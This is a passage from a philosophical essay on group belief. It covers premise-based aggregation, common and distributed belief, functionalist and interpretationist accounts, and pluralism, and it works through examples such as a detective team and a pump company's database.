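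For each disease, the average of the three members' probabilities is (0.99 + 0.99 + 0.93)/3, or 0.97. If the committee adopts these averages, the probability it gives to smoking being safe depends on how it thinks the risks are related. That probability could be as high as 0.97 if the committee thinks the risks are correlated closely enough. If it treats them as independent, the probability is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or a little over 0.91, which is too low for belief. In both cases, the premise-based account implies that the committee believes smoking is safe, because the account depends only on how many members believe each premise. Pettigrew therefore agrees with Lackey that the account is wrong, but thinks it sometimes gives the right answer in cases like hers.

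Pettigrew is probably too generous to the account. If the committee also averaged its members' probabilities for the conclusion, the result could not be more than 0.93, so the choice between premises and conclusion arises for degrees of confidence too. The new case is also much milder than Lackey's. Each of her directors believes that smoking causes one of the diseases, while each of Pettigrew's committee members is just short of confident enough to rule one out. If one director gave a probability of 0.05 that smoking doesn't cause emphysema, and the other two gave 0.99, the average would be about 0.68. No sensible way of combining the directors' opinions would make the company confident that smoking is safe, but the premise-based account gives the same result in both cases.

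### What everyone believes, and what follows from it

Logicians who study systems of several agents define group belief in other ways. They usually say that a person believes p if p is true in every situation the person considers possible. "Everyone believes p" means that each member of the group believes p. The group has a common belief that p if everyone believes p, everyone believes that everyone believes p, and so on without end. This is the definition of common knowledge with belief in place of knowledge, so a common belief can be false.

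In *Common Belief Revisited*, Ågotnes (2025) works out exactly which laws common belief obeys, given the usual assumptions about individuals: each person's beliefs are consistent, people believe that they believe whatever they believe, and when they don't believe something, they believe that they don't. The last assumption fails for common belief. Suppose Ann thinks that p is false, while Bob wrongly thinks that he and Ann commonly believe p. They have no common belief in p, because Ann doesn't believe it. But they also don't commonly believe that they lack this common belief, because Bob thinks they have it.

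Ågotnes shows that weaker laws replace the one that fails, and that one of them depends on how many people are in the group. Roughly, every chain of beliefs about beliefs starts with some member, so if a group of two has three chains, two of them must start with the same person. Groups of two therefore obey a law that groups of three do not. It would be odd if the logic of a single believer's beliefs depended on how many members that believer had, so common belief is better understood as a pattern among several people's beliefs than as the belief of one collective mind. Common belief also cannot go beyond what the members believe, since all of them must believe p.

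A group distributedly believes whatever follows from its members' beliefs taken together, which can include things that no member believes. If Ann believes that the bridge is closed, and Bob believes that the delivery will be late if the bridge is closed, they distributedly believe that the delivery will be late. Ann might not believe this herself because she doesn't know the delivery van's route, and Bob might not because he hasn't heard about the bridge.

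Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) define distributed belief using belief bases, which are lists of what each person explicitly believes. They merge the members' lists into one, and the group distributedly believes whatever can be deduced from it. For example, if one member believes p and another believes that p implies q, the group distributedly believes q.

### When members contradict each other

This definition works only if the members' beliefs are consistent with each other. If Cath joins Ann and Bob, and believes that the bridge is open, the merged list contains a contradiction. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so the three of them distributedly believe every proposition, including both that the delivery will be late and that it will be on time. Distributed knowledge does not have this problem, because people can know only what is true, and truths can't contradict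 each other.

Lorini and Rozplokhas repair the definition by giving each explicit belief a whole-number strength. If several members share a belief, the group holds it with their combined strength. Each possible situation has a total, which is the combined strength of the group's explicit beliefs that would be false in it. The higher the total, the less plausible the situation is for the group. The group believes p with strength at least k if p is true in every situation whose total is k or less. This means that p still follows from the group's explicit beliefs after one removes any selection of them with a combined strength of up to k.

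Their example is a committee that decides which research projects are fundable. Ann, Bob, Cath and John all firmly believe that a project is fundable if and only if its idea is innovative and its team is strong. Ann believes that the idea is innovative, and Cath that it isn't. Bob believes that the team is strong, and John that it isn't. Lorini and Rozplokhas leave the strengths as variables, but suppose that Ann's belief has strength 3, Bob's has strength 2, and Cath's and John's have strength 1 each. If everyone holds the rule itself much more strongly, only four situations matter:

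| Situation | Whose beliefs are false | Total strength | Fundable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovative idea, strong team | Cath, John | 2 | yes |
| Innovative idea, weak team | Cath, Bob | 3 | no |
| Unoriginal idea, strong team | Ann, John | 4 | no |
| Unoriginal idea, weak team | Ann, Bob | 5 | no |

At strength 2, only the situation with an innovative idea and a strong team counts, so the committee believes that the project is fundable. At strength 3, a situation in which it is not fundable also counts, so the committee believes it is fundable only up to strength 2. Below strength 2, no situation counts, so the committee still trivially believes everything. Lorini and Rozplokhas use this threshold of 2 to measure how much the members disagree, because beliefs with a combined strength of 2 must be removed before the rest are consistent.

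With these numbers, the committee believes that the project is fundable although no member does. Ann has no view about the team, and Bob has none about the idea. Cath and John each reject one of the two requirements, so they believe that the project is not fundable. As in premise-based aggregation, the stronger side wins on each premise and the conclusion follows, but here members' degrees of confidence also matter. Adding up strengths also assumes that the members are independent. If Ann and another member had heard about the idea from the same friend, that one piece of evidence would count twice.

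Another approach is to pool what members have observed instead of what they believe. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024) does this in a multi-agent planning system, where agents assume that things they can no longer see have not changed. Suppose Ann saw a coin showing heads at noon and still believes it does, but Bob saw it showing tails an hour later. Their beliefs contradict each other, but their observations don't, because both can be accurate. The more recent observation was tails, so the group believes that the coin shows tails.

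In *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models*, Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025) compute a group's beliefs from its members' pooled evidence. Observations are accurate in their system, but much evidence is misleading, so beliefs are based only on evidence that none of the other available evidence contradicts. If Ann has evidence for p and Bob has evidence against it, each may have a belief about p, but together they have none. A group may even know less than any of its members. Critics have seen this as a defect, but Baltag and colleagues argue that any realistic account will have the same result, because people can't reliably separate what they know from what they merely believe. The best they can do is share all their evidence, and one person's misleading evidence may undermine what another person knew.

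Baltag and colleagues call their notion virtual group knowledge because it is what the members would know if they shared their evidence. Brown describes a case in which this differs greatly from what the group actually believes. Ten detectives all believe that a local criminal, Bill, committed a murder, because he has confessed and his fingerprints were on the victim's wallet. Five other facts, including the time of the murder and delays to the trains, together show that Bill couldn't have reached the scene in time. Each fact is known to eight of the detectives, but none knows all five, so nobody realises that Bill is innocent.

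Brown uses the detective case against summative accounts, which imply that the team still believes Bill is guilty when its evidence shows that he isn't. But it would be very strange to say that a team about to charge Bill with murder believes he is innocent, even though his innocence follows from what its members know between them. The pencil sharpener case has much the same structure, since large majorities accept each premise and nobody draws the conclusion, although the factory might have some way of combining the results, while the detectives have not compared notes. A group seems to believe what follows from its members' beliefs only when something in the group draws the conclusion or acts on it.

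### Summative or non-summative?

Philosophers disagree about whether premise-based aggregation is a summative account. Pettigrew calls it summative because it determines a group's belief from its members' beliefs. On this definition, summativists can disagree about whether to count members' beliefs about the conclusion or about the premises.

Broncano-Berrocal calls the premise-based account non-summative. This fits his use of correlativism to separate summative from non-summative accounts, since the case of the three employees violates that principle. Brown also classifies the account as non-summative, describing summative accounts as those on which a group's belief in p depends on whether its members believe p. Suppose all three employees of a second company also reject the sacrifice, but because they all think the danger is slight. The members of the two companies have the same beliefs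 about the sacrifice, but on the premise-based account only the first company believes that it should make the sacrifice.

Lackey groups the account with Gilbert's for a different reason. As Hyska explains, Lackey takes the group's belief to depend on members' voluntary acts, such as voting. Directors who all know that smoking causes cancer could vote for whatever premises would allow the company to call smoking safe. Pettigrew's version counts what members believe about the premises, not how they vote. The directors could then change the company's belief only by changing their own, which is also true on Lackey's account. The name "premise-based aggregation" covers both versions, which may explain some of the disagreement about how to classify the account.

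Premise-based aggregation is non-summative on either version, because it lets the employees' company hold a view that none of them holds. This does not show that a group is anything more than its members. List and Pettit have used aggregation results to argue that group agency cannot be reduced to individual agency, but Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, rejects their argument, which he thinks relies on an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine what a group intends. The employees' answers to the three questions and the rule for combining them determine the company's view. If none of the employees had any opinion about the danger, the guard or the loss of pay, the company would have no view about the sacrifice.

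## Functionalist and interpretationist accounts

If the ten detectives together know enough to clear Bill but don't believe that he is innocent, then what a group believes seems to depend on what it does with its information. Functionalists build on this idea, holding that a state is a belief because of what causes it and what it does, whatever it is made of. A company can then believe something if it contains a state with the causes and effects of a belief, whether that state is in a director's head, in a filing cabinet, or spread across several departments.

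### The work a belief does

Brown illustrates the view with the belief that it is raining. Evidence of rain tends to cause this belief. It leads to further beliefs, such as that the washing will get wet, and a person who wants dry washing will bring it in. Applied to a group, the same idea gives a role with four parts:

1. The group's evidence tends to produce the state.
2. The state combines with the group's other beliefs to produce new ones.
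3. Together with the group's goals, the state guides what the group does.
4. The state tends to disappear when the evidence turns against it.

The functionalist definition of belief looks circular because it mentions evidence and goals, which seem to be mental states themselves. Functionalists usually reply by defining all the states at once. They assert, in a single long statement called a Ramsey sentence, that there are states x, y and z that stand in a certain pattern of causes and effects. A belief is then whatever occupies the place of x in the pattern.

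Miragoli (2025), in *Essays on Knowledge and Justice*, offers a sentence of this kind for groups. Roughly, perceiving p or reflecting on it tends to cause the group's belief that p, which tends to produce certain other states and to lead the group to assert p or act to bring p about. The last clause can't be right, because a company that believes its warehouse is going to flood does not try to flood it. Acting to bring p about is an effect of desiring p, so the clause should say that the group tends to act in ways that would serve its goals if p were true.

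### From a report to a changed decision

Suppose a company makes water pumps. A laboratory reports that the rubber seals in lot 14 fail above 60 °C. A clerk types this limit into the company's database without knowing where the company uses the seals. A storekeeper has already recorded that lot 14 went into the pumps for order 207. A saleswoman who has never heard of lot 14 has recorded that the customer for order 207 will pump water at 80 °C. Overnight, the planning software compares the entries and marks the pumps in order 207 as likely to leak. In the morning, a dispatcher sees that the order is on hold, with no reason given, and leaves the crates in place. The purchasing system orders different seals, the accounts system sets money aside for a late delivery, and the customer gets a letter with a new date.

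Nobody at the company believes that these pumps will leak. The clerk, the storekeeper and the saleswoman each know one relevant fact, and the dispatcher knows only about the hold. But evidence has put the company in a state whose effects make sense if the pumps will leak and the company wants to keep its customer. In April, the laboratory writes that its thermometer was faulty and the seals are safe up to 95 °C. The clerk corrects the limit, the mark disappears, and the company ships the pumps.

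If the mark only stopped the crates, it would be hard to distinguish from an order not to ship them. It resembles a belief because its effects depend on what else the company believes and wants. If the customer were a college that wanted leaky pumps for its apprentices to repair, the same mark should lead the company to ship the crates at once. If the software can't adjust for such a purpose, the case for calling the mark a belief is weaker.

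Lackey's objection to beliefs of this kind is that a group does something only if at least one member contributes to it, so it is unclear how a group could act on information that no member has. Kallestrup answers that members can divide up the work of acting just as they divide up the work of finding out. The dispatcher acts on the hold without needing to know about the seals. The link between the two is deliberate, because the company arranged in advance for holds to depend on what its records imply.

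### What has to be inside the group

According to List and Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency*, a group agent must have beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them, and it must be at least minimally rational. As Brown explains, this means that its attitudes must fit the facts, fit one another, and lead to suitable actions. The discursive dilemma concerns the second requirement. A pump company that correctly recorded the faulty seals but kept shipping the pumps would fail the third. None of these conditions specifies what the group must be made of.

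The philosopher Alexander Bird starts from the division of labour. One inspiration for his distributed model is Edwin Hutchins's study of a naval ship, the USS *Palau*, whose crew members each had a particular task in bringing it into port. The crew as a whole could keep track of the ship's position even if no single person knew it. As Miragoli sets out the model, such a group must produce outputs that state something and have mechanisms whose function is to make those outputs more likely to be true. The outputs must also feed into social action or further inquiry. Science qualifies because it produces papers, referees check them, and other researchers build on them. A paper can contribute while sitting on a shelf, so Bird counts records and instruments among the parts of the system that knows.

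One difficulty for functionalists is saying where such a system ends. Suppose physicists working on a single project live in different countries and mail their results to one another. If everyone who helps produce the conclusion belongs to the group, the postal workers do too. To avoid this, Miragoli identifies the group first, by ordinary social facts, and only then asks how it forms its beliefs. This excludes the postal workers, but it does not settle whether equipment is part of the system. If the pump company's database runs on another firm's computers, a functionalist has to explain why the database is part of the company's memory when the postal service is not part of the physicists' team.

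Bryce Huebner, who also defends group minds, pays more attention to what happens between input and output. He requires a group to have internal states that can represent the world as being a certain way, and whose function is to carry relevant information in a form that can guide behaviour. The pump company seems to qualify, because its software combines separate entries that stand for the seals' limit, the lot used in each order and the customer's temperature. A company that prospered only because its old habits happened to suit the market would not qualify, even if its conduct looked sensible from outside.

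### The intentional stance

Interpretationists focus on how a system looks from outside. They hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. This idea comes largely from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of making predictions. From the physical stance, one can work out an Olympic diver's path from her mass and the law of gravity. From the design stance, one expects a toaster to brown bread because that is what it is for. From the intentional stance, one works out what a rational agent in the system's position ought to believe and want, and predicts that the system will act accordingly. One could say that the toaster wants to make toast, but this would add nothing to what one can predict from its design. The physical and design stances are often hopeless for predicting human behaviour.

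In *Interpreting Organizations*, Tollefsen argues that something is an intentional agent if and only if it is interpretable. She adds that an interpretable agent has a "rational point of view". The agent's actions must make sense from this point of view, and the agent must also deliberate from it and have authority and responsibility there. She thinks organisations meet this condition. A market presumably does not, even if an economist can predict its prices by treating it as if it had beliefs.

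List and Pettit draw on both functionalism and interpretationism, which usually agree. The two theories may disagree, however, about a chain of shops that copies every price change its larger rival makes. Someone who credited the chain with shrewd beliefs about demand would predict its prices very well, although nothing in the chain responds to demand. A functionalist would therefore deny that it has these beliefs. An interpretationist could deny it too, because the predictions would fail if the rival started setting prices that ignored demand. Whether the theories differ here depends on how many hypothetical situations the interpretationist takes into account.

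The two accounts also disagree about the pump company, but in the opposite direction. An engineer who understood the planning software could predict every hold from the database and would gain nothing by supposing that the company believed anything. Interpretationism therefore seems to imply that the company has no belief about order 207. Functionalism does not imply this, because on that view it doesn't matter whether someone could predict the hold in another way. The customer, who knows nothing about the software, would still do best to treat the company as a believer. It would be odd if the company's beliefs depended on who was predicting its behavior, so interpretationists have to say whose predictions count.

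### Brown's argument from direction of fit

Brown argues that functionalism and interpretationism explain an essential feature of belief better than their rivals do. Beliefs are meant to match the world, while desires are meant to have the world match them. If Sydney looks in the fridge and finds no beer, she should stop believing there is one there, but she can still want one. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Some treat it only as a standard that beliefs ought to meet. Brown's argument depends on the stronger claim that a believer's states must, to some degree, actually respond to evidence. She applies this requirement to a believer's states as a whole, since a conspiracy theorist may hold one belief that no evidence would shift.

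Lackey used direction of fit against Gilbert, arguing that the tobacco company's jointly accepted position depends on what the company wants to be true, and so is more like a desire than a belief. Brown applies the same test to summative accounts, including Lackey's own.

To apply it, we need to know what a group's evidence is. Brown considers two views that a summativist might naturally hold. On the pooled view, a fact is part of a group's evidence if it is part of some member's evidence. On the shared view, it must be part of most members' evidence.

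Brown tests the pooled view with the example of an academic department whose members all believe that a colleague will be the next chair, because it is her turn and she is competent. The head of the university then tells her privately that she will have a different job. On the pooled view, the department now has evidence that she won't be chair. But nobody else has heard the news, so the others still believe that she will be chair, and on a summative account the department does too.

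The detectives are a counterexample for the shared view. They all know about Bill's confession and fingerprints, and eight of them know each of the other five facts:

| Fact | Detectives who do not know it |
|---|---|
| The murder took place at 11.00 at Edinburgh Waverley station | 1 and 2 |
| Bill was in Inverkeithing at 10.25 | 3 and 4 |
| Local trains leave Inverkeithing for Waverley on the hour and at 20 and 40 minutes past, and take 10 minutes | 5 and 6 |
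| The Aberdeen to London train due at Inverkeithing at 10.30 was 30 minutes late | 7 and 8 |
| When that train is 30 minutes late, so are local trains from Inverkeithing | 9 and 10 |

They also all know that the train is the fastest way to make the journey. The 10.40 would not have left until 11.10, so Bill could not have been at Waverley at 11.00. (This assumes that the delays began after about 10.30. If the 10.00 train was also half an hour late, Bill could have caught it and arrived at 10.40, but Brown could easily change the timetable to rule this out.) All six facts are part of the team's evidence on the shared view, so the team's belief, on a summative account, conflicts with its evidence.

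A summativist could say that a group's evidence includes only what every member knows. Brown thinks this is too strict, because a government may have evidence that unemployment is falling even if one minister hasn't read the briefing. This restriction would not completely solve the problem either. Suppose all ten detectives know that a witness saw Bill elsewhere, but each also has a different private reason for thinking him guilty. They may all believe he is guilty, although the only evidence they share suggests he is not.

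Lackey's account also requires the bases of the members' beliefs to fit together. Brown replies with one of Lackey's own cases, in which 100 museum guards believe that a man stole a painting. Twenty believe it because they think the thief came out of the men's bathroom, and another twenty because they think the thief had a goatee. Of the other three sets of twenty, one thinks the thief was greeted as "Sir", one that the thief had a baritone voice, and one that the thief was called William. These reasons are compatible, so on Lackey's account the guards as a group believe that the thief was a man. But each set of guards also has evidence against another set's reason. For example, the first twenty know that the goatee was fake, and the second twenty know that the bathroom was for families. If the guards shared all their evidence, they would have no reason left to think that the thief was a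 man.

Lackey can say that the guards have a group belief and that it is unjustified. Her account of justified group belief already requires that a belief survive full disclosure of this kind, so the case does not show that she contradicts herself. Brown's more general complaint is that, on Lackey's account, a group's beliefs respond to evidence only because each member responds to their own evidence, and nothing connects the group's beliefs to what its members know between them.

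Summativists can add that individuals, too, often fail to put their evidence together. Brown replies that people fail because they have limited time and intelligence, while the department needed only to connect two simple pieces of information. But people can also fail to make simple connections. A person can know that the library is shut on Mondays and that today is Monday, and still set off for the library. It is also doubtful that the department had the second piece of information. Brown (2022), in *Group Belief for a Reason*, asks whether a fact becomes part of a group's evidence when one member learns it and keeps it private.

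Someone who distrusts the idea of direction of fit may still have to accept Brown's requirement, because on a popular theory, agents are responsible for what they do only if they can respond to reasons, including evidence. This is especially awkward for Lackey because she is concerned with blame.

### Clues that nobody has combined

Brown holds that functionalism and interpretationism do better because each makes responding to evidence part of what it is to have beliefs. Functionalists count evidence among the causes that define the role of belief. Interpretationists ascribe the beliefs that a rational agent ought to have in the circumstances.

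But neither theory implies that the detectives notice the timetable. The team's view that Bill is guilty directs everything the team does, so functionalists can hardly deny that this view is a belief. An interpreter who treated all six facts as the team's evidence and assumed that the team was rational would wrongly expect it to let Bill go.

Brown can reply that the scattered facts are not the team's evidence. Philosophers commonly hold that a fact is part of someone's evidence only if they stand in the right relation to it, such as knowing it. For a functionalist, the team knows when the murder took place only if some state of the team plays the functional role of that knowledge, and the separate memories of eight detectives may not play that role. If they don't, the team's belief would fit the evidence it has. A summativist can't easily give the same reply, because on a summative account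 the team knows whatever most of its members know.

The reply works only while the facts remain in the detectives' heads. Suppose the detectives have all typed up their notes, so that the six facts are on different pages of a case file the team uses every day. A functionalist should now count the facts as the team's evidence, yet nobody has read the pages side by side, and the team still thinks Bill is guilty. The functionalist can call this a lapse in a team whose beliefs usually respond to its evidence. But a summativist can likewise call it a lapse in a team whose members usually talk to one another.

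A team needs some way of bringing its evidence together, and Brown describes several. It could give all the evidence to one person or a computer, or it could divide the work so that nobody sees all of it. For example, more than a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, mostly between 1961 and 1981, in 300 to 500 papers totaling 5,000 to 10,000 pages. No individual could check the whole proof, but specialists understood each part, and someone would probably have noticed a serious error. Brown concedes that these mathematicians may be too loosely connected to count as an agent.

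All these methods would also help a group on a summative account, as long as its members heard the result. The accounts differ only when the result changes what the group does but not what its members believe. In *Pluralism About Group Knowledge*, Hiller and Randall (2023) discuss two versions of a case in which police officers have each learned something about a missing boy, and the pieces together show which neighbourhood he is in. In Lackey's original version, nobody puts the pieces together, and Hiller and Randall agree that the department does not know where he is. In their own version, a computer collates the officers' information, prints the answer and sends it to someone outside the department. No officer has seen the printout, but Hiller and Randall think the department now knows where the boy is.

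In the second version, a functionalist, unlike a summativist, can say that the department responded to its evidence. Brown's argument therefore works for groups that have such a mechanism. For a team with no way of combining its clues, functionalism does no better than a summative account.

### Whether too many things count as believers

If a belief is whatever plays a certain role, a great many things may have beliefs. Miragoli welcomes this result for some unorganised populations. His example is a widespread belief in Scotland that there is a cost-of-living crisis. News reports and rising rents cause the belief, and it may lead to protests or even a new political party. No individual's belief could have those effects, so Miragoli ascribes the belief to the population as well as to its members. He does not ascribe a group belief to people at a bus stop who believe that the bus is coming,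 because it would have no effects beyond those of their separate beliefs.

However, a difference in effects is weak evidence for a further belief. When millions of people put the kettle on at half-time in a football match, they can strain the electricity grid as no single kettle could, but there is no additional kettle beyond the individual ones. Miragoli partly agrees, since he says that the population's belief is nothing more than the sum of individual beliefs. So for populations, his functionalism is hard to distinguish from a summative account.

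Miragoli also considers the objection that his view gives groups beliefs they don't have. For example, jurors may all have seen conclusive but inadmissible proof of guilt, and acquit. If groups can form beliefs both by adding up members' opinions and by deliberating together, this jury seems to believe both that the defendant is guilty and that he is innocent. Miragoli replies that the same people can make up more than one group. The board of a music magazine may choose one song as the best of the month, and its members, who are old friends, may discover in the pub that they all prefer another. The board and the circle of friends then have different beliefs. Similarly, the law determines how a jury reaches its view, so the private opinion belongs only to the jurors as a collection of people.

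This avoids the contradiction by appealing to a fact about juries rather than to the functional role of belief. A more direct functionalist answer is that the jurors' private opinion never functioned as a belief of the jury, because it had no influence on the jury's reasoning or verdict.

It is harder to say how little a system can do and still have beliefs. In a central heating system, cold air produces a state that turns on the boiler. To avoid counting that state as a belief, functionalists can require a belief to combine with many other states and to have different effects as the system's goals change. But systems can meet these requirements to different degrees, and functionalists have not said much about where to draw the line. Miragoli quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's complaint that functionalists often endorse the theory without even sketching the relationships they have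 in mind.

### Whether group agents are useful fictions

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, argues that only individuals are agents, though it can be convenient to talk as if groups were. He relies on Dennett's principle of parsimony, which says that we should ascribe no more intelligence or rationality to a system than we need in order to understand its behaviour. List and Pettit accept this principle, but they think some groups qualify as agents under it, because the discursive dilemma forces a group that wants consistent views to control its own judgments to some extent.

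Moen accepts the dilemma is real but thinks individuals remain in control. The breach of contract case illustrates his argument. The court's verdict depends on whether it votes on the two premises or on liability itself, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the outcome. The judges can also vote strategically. If the two who each accept only one premise care mostly about the verdict, each can vote against the premise they accept, and both premises will fail.

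Members can even lead a group to reject something they all believe. Suppose all three judges think that there was a contract, but two of them are determined to prevent a finding of liability and are unsure how the others will vote on the breach. Both vote that there was no contract, so this becomes the court's finding. Their wish to prevent a finding of liability explains the result. Moen describes a case with this structure and argues that anyone who treated the group as a single rational agent would be baffled, since the evidence was plain to everyone.

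A functionalist can agree about this case. The evidence did not produce the court's finding, so there is good reason to deny that the finding is a belief. The argument against group agents in general is less convincing. Moen cites a theorem that any procedure with at least three possible outcomes is open to manipulation unless one person dictates the result. But members may not manipulate the procedure on a given occasion, and they often don't know enough about one another's votes to try.

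List and Pettit compare a group's members to the neurons in a brain. We explain what people do by their beliefs, even though neurons produce all their behavior. Moen answers that neurons, unlike members, don't have aims of their own. This difference matters when members are trying to steer a vote. But nobody at the pump company was trying to hold order 207, and no employee's beliefs or wishes about that order explain the hold. One could still explain it by listing the database entries and program steps, without mentioning any belief of the company's. If the existence of such an explanation makes the company's belief a fiction, a complete neuroscience would make people's beliefs fictions too. Pettit holds that a group's agency is not fictional once it is reliably useful to treat the group as an agent.

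### Whether a group's beliefs can change when its members' minds do not

Kallestrup accepts that a group can know something that no member knows, but holds that facts about the members always determine what the group knows. These facts include their mental states, their deliberations and their relations within the group's structure. Two groups whose operative members are alike in all these ways must know the same things. He illustrates this with a case of Bird's in which a physicist tries to prove p while a mathematician tries to prove that q follows from p. They have no further contact. An assistant has a paper with the final step already written, and submits it for publication after receiving both proofs. Kallestrup thinks that the team knows q, though neither scientist knows that the other has finished.

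Bird thinks a group's knowledge can depend on more than this. In another of his cases, a scientist called Dr N publishes a discovery in an obscure field. Years later, Dr N is dead, and everyone else who knew of the paper has died or forgotten it. A researcher then finds it through an index and makes it famous. Bird holds that science knew of the discovery all along. On this view, if the only copy had burned during those years, science would have lost this knowledge without a change in any scientist's mind. Kallestrup sides with Lackey, who denies that science knew of the discovery in the meantime. He thinks a believer must have the information ready to use, in memory or something like it, and the scientists were merely in a position to find it out.

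Hiller and Randall reply that this depends on the group's practices. Scientists routinely search indexes, so their community possesses what is in its journals. A similar crowd with access to the same library, but no practice of consulting it, would only be disposed to learn what is there. The information does not have to be easy to retrieve. An organisation keeps its beliefs when its network fails for a day, just as a person who can't recall a name may still know it. But Hiller and Randall deny that a group already believes conclusions it has yet to work out. Mathematicians who will need three years to prove a theorem do not believe it in the first week.

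Dr N's paper is a weak example for functionalists, because it had no effect on what scientists did while it was forgotten. The pump company is a better one. Suppose a fault in the database changes the seals' limit from 60 to 90 overnight. The mark disappears and the crates leave in the morning, although no employee has changed their mind. Kallestrup could count the database as part of the relations between employees, but that would give up most of his disagreement with Bird. Otherwise he has to say that the company's view of the pumps has not changed, even though it now ships them, cancels the new seals and tells the customer to expect the pumps on time. Hiller and Randall think that a group's information can vary in this way, but they are less sure that it amounts to belief. They do not think that groups are conscious, and would settle for calling such states "belief-proxies".

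## Whether "the group believes" has one meaning

Summative accounts work well for train passengers, and functionalism for the company that made the leaky pumps. Philosophers are usually monists about group belief: they think all group beliefs are of one kind, so they assume only one of these accounts can be right. Pluralists think there are several kinds, each with its own conditions, so both accounts may be right about different kinds. Tuomela, List and Meijers are pluralists who match kinds of belief to kinds of group. As Broncano-Berrocal reports, Meijers thinks organised groups have beliefs based on agreement, while unorganised ones have only the sort of belief that an opinion poll measures.

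In a 2021 blog post, Pettigrew defends pluralism by comparing group belief with probability. Philosophers now distinguish the chance that something will happen from a person's confidence that it will, and few of them ask which is the real probability. Pettigrew thinks the idea of group belief likewise has several uses, and that no single account suits them all. A historian who says what Russia believed about Rasputin is summarising people's opinions. Someone who says a university believes women's work is worth less than men's may be explaining its pay and promotions, even if hardly anyone there thinks so.

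To choose a punishment, a court might need to know what a tobacco company believed. A fine may be suitable if most of the directors believed that smoking was harmful, because shareholders who lose money will put pressure on the board. If the belief came from the company's system of committees and reports, an order to change that system might make more sense. A monist can agree that the court should consider all this but deny that each of these facts about the company is a belief.

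### Sources of ambiguity

By 2022, Pettigrew had concluded that reports of group belief have so many meanings that people should stop making them. Some of the ambiguity is about which members count. "Russia" refers to Russians in general in the 1916 sentence about Rasputin, but to a few diplomats in the 1917 sentence about Brest-Litovsk. Pettigrew compares this to using "Downing Street" for the British government. Hearers use what they know to work out who is meant. The Rasputin sentence would be false of the imperial family, who mostly thought well of him, and true but hardly worth saying of the noblemen who murdered him. A hearer who knew nothing about Rasputin couldn't rule out either reading.

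The meaning of "the group believes" may also depend on which of the members' views the speaker is combining. The pencil sharpener testers seem to believe the batch is safe if we combine their views on each test, but not if we combine their views on the batch.

The threshold can also vary. Pettigrew thinks it would be a stretch to say that Russia believed Rasputin was evil if those who thought so outnumbered the rest by one. The right threshold may depend on what the hearer is going to do. Suppose 70 per cent of the people who work on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change believe that temperatures won't rise by more than 3 °C. Pettigrew would tell a historian that the panel believes this, but might not say so to a policymaker whose plans depended on it. What the other 30 per cent think may also matter. If 70 per cent of Russians thought Rasputin was evil and the rest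 had no opinion, it seems true that Russia believed he was evil. If the rest thought he was good, it seems less true. Pettigrew suggests subtracting the share who disbelieve from the share who believe, which gives 70 points in the first case and 40 in the second.

For organisations, there is also the question of which procedure settles the group's view. In Pettigrew's example, three members of a hiring committee rank four candidates:

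| | Agnes | Bethany | Caleb | Dragan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The committee members talk it over and agree to present Caleb as the best, perhaps because he is the only candidate nobody ranked last. Pettigrew thinks that the committee then believes Caleb is the best. But suppose the official rules forbid discussion and give the job to the candidate with the lowest total, who is Agnes. Pettigrew thinks that the committee then believes in one sense that Caleb is the best and in another that Agnes is. A summativist needs only one sense. Two of the three members think Agnes is the best, so the committee believes that she is, and it has only agreed to put Caleb forward.

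If official rules can settle what a group believes, a tobacco company could apparently write rules under which it believes that smoke contains no carcinogens. Pettigrew accepts this, but says the company would still be liable. He compares it to someone pouring a drink for a guest when a housemate's message appears, warning that one of the bottles in the fridge contains white spirit. If he doesn't open the message to find out which bottle, and the guest falls ill, he is to blame even though he didn't know the drink was harmful. This is a good reason not to make liability depend entirely on belief, but it doesn't show that the rules would make the company believe that smoke contains no carcinogens. The person pouring the drink doesn't seem to believe that it is safe just because he has avoided finding out.

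Some of these ambiguities have little to do with the word "believes". "Russia" also refers to different people in "Russia was hungry" and "Russia signed the treaty", but nobody concludes that "hungry" has several meanings. If the threshold for group belief varies with the stakes, "believes" is more like "tall", which has the same meaning for basketball players and children even though the standard is higher for basketball players. A monist can accept that hearers often have to work out which members count and how many are enough. The questions of level and procedure are harder for monists, because two people could agree about whose opinions matter and how many are needed, and still disagree about what the group believes.

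### How hearers go wrong

Ambiguity is often harmless. Few people who hear that Bob went to the bank will wonder whether he went to a river. Pettigrew argues that the ambiguity in reports of group belief is worse, because hearers are likely to misunderstand the reports and form beliefs that are far from the truth. Suppose a news report says that Bangladesh believes Russia's invasion of Ukraine is just, when the top government officials believe this but most citizens don't. A European reader who knows little about Bangladesh may take the report to be about Bangladeshis in general. Readers who already think Bangladeshis are militaristic are especially likely to do so, and will then take the report as further evidence for their prejudice.

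Hearers can also mistake a summary of opinion for the official view of an organisation. If most LGBT+ people in a city believe that marriage equality is a priority, someone might truthfully say that the LGBT+ community believes it. The word "community" may suggest a body with procedures and spokespeople, and people are usually willing to speak for it. Pettigrew takes this point from the political scientist Adolph Reed Jr, who applied it to talk of "the Black community" in the 1990s. Hearers who wonder how a spokesperson could know what everyone thinks may conclude that everyone in the community thinks alike.

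Pettigrew recommends giving up such reports, at least where misunderstanding is likely. Speakers can instead say which people they mean, or give enough background to make it clear. This is good advice about countries and communities, since "most Bangladeshi ministers believe" is hardly longer than "Bangladesh believes". The advice is harder to follow for the pump company, where no employee had the belief and a full description of the company's state would take a paragraph. Pettigrew replies that an ambiguous short sentence doesn't communicate the idea either. But he gives no figures for how often people misunderstand these reports, and a customer told that the company believes its pumps will leak would probably understand well enough.

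### Three kinds of belief in one company

Broncano-Berrocal's pluralistic summativism accepts the reports of group belief and holds that simple, operative-member and weighted summativism are each right about one kind of group belief. Simple summativism describes dominant beliefs, which enough of the group's members as a whole hold. Operative-member summativism describes operative beliefs, which enough of the operative members hold. Weighted summativism describes authorized beliefs, which are held by enough of the members whose opinions carry the weight to settle the group's position.

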